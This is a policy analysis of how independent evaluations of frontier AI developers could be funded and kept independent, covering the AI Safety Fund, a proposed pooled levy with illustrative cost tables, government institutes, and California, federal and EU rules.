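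If a developer refuses to share information, an assessor can either give it a low score or make a best guess. Buck points out that guessing gives companies with unusually poor safeguards a reason to hide them. But a low score may be wrong, and the company's staff will know if it is. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers' safety practices, at first scored Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. It seems better to publish what the evaluator asked for and what the developer refused, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI allows, and not to score the missing information.

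### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's four founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, finance a shared fund for outside research. The other backers are the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. METR alone raised about seven times as much in six months of 2026.

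The fund made its first grants in April 2024, to researchers it had approached, for work on new ways to evaluate frontier models. It then held an open call covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, which closed in January 2025. The Forum lists no later call, though it invites researchers to register their interest in future rounds. A laboratory can't plan several years of work around such an irregular schedule.

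The rules in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited grants to projects on deployed models. The companies behind the fund control access to their unreleased models and training records, but they offered grant recipients only money.

It is also unclear how independent the fund's management still is. The Forum names an outside organisation, Meridian Prime, as the fund's independent administrator. But in July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie said the fund had "initially" been run independently by the Meridian Institute, which suggests that the arrangement had changed. The Forum could settle this by publishing who now chooses the projects.

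### Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to finance a much larger fund for independent assessments, an idea inspired by the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a fatal steam boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Its successors now inspect a wide range of products, including cars and medical devices.

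Under the plan, each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, an amount Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large listed companies. Contributions would rise automatically as companies built more. Philanthropists could also contribute, and the Frontier Model Forum could bring the first members together and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund.

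An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Separate management would ease concerns about competition law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would need good internal security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems. It would update its list of approved methods as the technology changed. Assessors would rotate away from a company after a set period. They could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

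This plan handles the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators well, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this is the most important problem to fix. The plan is weaker on access. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have enough access, and suggest secure environments that would protect trade secrets and model weights. But the fund could not force a company to open its records, accept a sanction or keep contributing after a harsh report.

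Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually supply some of the pressure by charging less to companies that pass credible assessments. Insurers have reason to want accurate assessments because they pay when something goes wrong. Some are already interested. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, donated to AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. But Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks are global and systemic, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They think stronger liability laws would have to come first.

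Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled or government funding in the long term, CNBC reports, but its statement doesn't commit it to anything. The company could make the endorsement more convincing by naming a sum and a date, because a pool needs a first contributor.

A law could make contributions compulsory, so that no company could stop paying over an unwelcome finding. In November, a panel of experts convened by California's governor proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than to evaluation teams.

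A developer can reduce a surcharge on audits by buying less scrutiny. If the rate were 10%, a thorough $5 million audit would incur a surcharge of $500,000, while a superficial $500,000 audit would incur only $50,000. A levy on computing power would avoid this problem.

### What 12 teams would cost

Suppose a pooled fund employs 12 six-person teams year-round and pays their full cost. Ten teams evaluate developers, and two repeat a random fifth of the tests.

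AVERI wanted $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year, which is a rough guide to staff costs. AVERI doesn't carry out audits, so the estimate adds $1.2 million per team for running models, enough for three investigations that use as many tokens as METR's did.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and overheads | 72 people at about $464,000 each | $33.4 million |
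| Use of models | $1.2 million for each of 12 teams | $14.4 million |
| Running the fund | A guess | $2.2 million |
| Total | | $50.0 million |

The fund divides this among developers according to what they spend on computing power, whether they own the computers or rent them:

developer's contribution = cost of the fund × developer's computing spending ÷ all developers' computing spending

The five developers in the next table and their spending are invented. Developer C rents all its computers, so the last column shows what would happen if the fund counted only capital spending, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest.

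| Developer | Computing spending per year | Contribution | Contribution if rented computers don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $24.0 million | $28.6 million |
| B | $40 billion | $16.0 million | $19.0 million |
| C | $20 billion | $8.0 million | Nothing |
| D | $4 billion | $1.6 million | $1.9 million |
| E | $1 billion | $0.4 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $125 billion | $50.0 million | $50.0 million |

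Each developer pays 0.04% of its computing spending. If the fund had to double its staff costs to compete with developers' salaries, the rate would rise to about 0.07%. If developers supplied the tokens free, it would fall below 0.03%. The fund costs at most a quarter of the yearly average that Anthropic alone expects to invest in its work with Accenture.

Frontier developers could easily afford a pool of this size. Finding 72 evaluators would be harder, because that is well above METR's entire full-time staff. A new fund would probably have to start with three or four teams, and might spend its first years hiring staff away from existing evaluation organizations unless it also paid for training.

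The formula would need rules for companies that both develop models and rent out computers. If company A owned the computers that company C used, the fund could count the same machines twice. The fund would also need someone to check the figures that companies submit, which ordinary accountants do well.

### Government institutes as a way in

A government institute could use its own access to help outside researchers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the American and British institutes began with consultations and later tested the company's systems at several stages of development. The institutes brought knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence and threats that few nonprofits have.

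Suppose such an institute wanted to know whether a new training method hides deception. It could give a university team a three-year grant, vet the team's members, and let them work with the institute's own testers whenever a developer provided a model. The developer would negotiate with one institute instead of dozens of research groups, and the university team would keep its funding while it waited for the next model.

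UK AISI already tests models and pays outside researchers, but it hasn't used the Alignment Project to give those researchers access to the models it tests. Doing so would probably require developers' consent, since an agreement that gives government staff access to a model may not cover outside researchers.

Anthropic cooperates with both institutes voluntarily, so an institute can lose its access much as METR can. In June 2026, a White House executive order asked for early access to AI models, and two days later members of Congress published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029. That is twice the cost of the invented fund, although Congress would have to appropriate the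 money separately. The draft would also have the Energy Department, NSF and the federal standards agency set up a testbed for public and private laboratories to evaluate AI together.

The bill's sponsors later split it into 11 parts, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Publication could be the hardest part of this arrangement, because a researcher inside a government institute would have to respect both the developer's trade secrets and national security restrictions. These limits are unavoidable in a study of biological weapons, but they could also delay or suppress harmless results, such as findings on whether training rewards flattery. The researcher should therefore agree with the institute beforehand on what counts as sensitive.

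### California's two acts

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two acts on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified auditors as *independent verification organisations*, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors.

The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organisations to accept payment from the company they assess "at reasonable market rates". Neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The act also states that developers do not have to hire one.

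A developer might still choose to be audited, because an audit is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from its model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. Legislators were wise to drop this provision, because it would have made a certificate very valuable and given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

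AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors can sell these audits. An auditor can't seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit, though an earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors' registration fees pay only for running the register.

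These rules won't cover all the research outsiders do at a developer. For example, a study of whether a training run rewarded deception may not count as an audit of compliance with state law, and if it doesn't, the ban on discussing employment wouldn't apply.

The public may also learn more about the auditors than about the models. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company. Under SB 813, an organisation's annual reports to the state cover its methods and funding, and it must describe and justify any redactions. A developer that wants people to trust an audit could agree in the contract to publish it.

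Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the deadlines forward, so the state must now publish its criteria for designation by 1 May 2027 and open the register that year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked the panel of experts to consider stronger measures, including making frontier developers host a designated organisation on site, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports.

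In its November recommendations, the panel proposed compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, under standards set by the state (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). It also proposed that the state license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. These measures would largely fix the weaknesses of the September acts. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills based on these proposals.

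### Federal and European rules

Under the FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, licensed verifiers would compete for developers' business and could develop their own methods. The government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work didn't hold up in practice. Fathom (2026), which helped draft the bill, argues that this approach would keep up with the science better than writing one testing method into law.

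Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December 2026 that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws, so California could still impose stricter rules. Congress has not passed it.

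The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it sets out situations in which companies need independent assessments. Kahn reports that, under the code, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should also give external evaluators free access for testing. Free access could spare an evaluator a token bill like METR's $400,000, but the evaluator would still need funding from another source for salaries.

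| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers use outside evaluators? | What it does about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | California law | No | Lets the assessed company pay, but never according to the result |
| AB 1405 | California law | No | Charges auditors to fund the register |
| California panel's proposals | Recommendations | Yes | Would add a surcharge to audit fees for public computing |
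| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Yes, in the July version | Developers would hire verifiers in the July version |
| EU code of practice | In use, as a guide to complying with the AI Act | In some situations | Asks for free access to models |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split into 11 bills | No general duty for developers in the CAISI provisions | Would authorise money for a government institute |

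None of these rules creates a pool to pay independent evaluators. SB 813, which deals most directly with their funding, is written on the assumption that the developer will usually be the client.

### Capture and the advantage of large firms

Companies that pay into a pool will want a say in how it works. Koivula and Tlaie would have industry advise on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods to approve. If the companies persuaded the fund to approve only tests of finished models, the assessors could be completely independent and still never see a training record. The AI Safety Fund's restriction to deployed models had this effect, whatever the reason for the restriction.

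SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups, alongside safety experts. The engineers should be included because they know which tests are feasible and how their systems fail. But a fund or a regulator could publish their advice and keep the engineers out of the final decision. A compulsory levy would also need protection from legislators, who might cut the rate under pressure from companies or spend the money on something else.

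CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the two California acts. Neither act requires them to give evaluators access, so they gave up little by supporting the acts. Their support doesn't prove that the acts are weak, since both companies also say they want independent evaluation. A better test of whether they do will be whether they support compulsory testing by state-assigned auditors.

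Licensing could also favour large accounting firms over the small teams that know most about AI. Registered auditors in California must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and describe their procedures with reference to recognised standards. Accounting firms already do this kind of paperwork, unlike a three-person interpretability group. AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements, and SB 813 directs the state to accept suitable work done for other audits, which large firms already sell.

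Large firms would still be useful for some of the work. Buck distinguishes producing facts about a model from analysing the evidence for a developer's claims, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. An accounting firm could check whether staff followed the developer's procedures after an alarm, while a specialist group tested whether the alarm could detect a deceptive model. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, suggests teams that combine auditors, security testers, safety researchers and academics. A licence that covered only part of an assessment would let small groups join such teams without first developing an accounting firm's administrative capacity.

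BSA, a trade group for software companies, argues that it is too early for a state to license verifiers. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the objection has some merit while evaluators still disagree about what makes a good assessment. Early criteria could favour the methods that are easiest to document. California's act requires regular reviews of its criteria, which will help if the state is willing to remove organisations whose methods are outdated.

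### Research that nobody orders

A licensed verifier earns its income from assessments, and a pool like Koivula and Tlaie's would fund them. Neither would normally pay for a proof about honest training or an untried interpretability method, so such projects would still need grants.

A levy could pay for some open research if it raised more than the assessments cost. In the invented example, increasing the rate from 0.04% to 0.05% would raise $62.5 million a year and leave $12.5 million after assessments, about a third of what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. A separate grant-maker could distribute this money in awards of three to five years, and applicants would not need a developer to approve their research questions.

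The founders of such a fund should write a fixed share for open research into its rules. Otherwise its managers would find a good reason to spend that money on urgent evaluations every time a developer released a new model.
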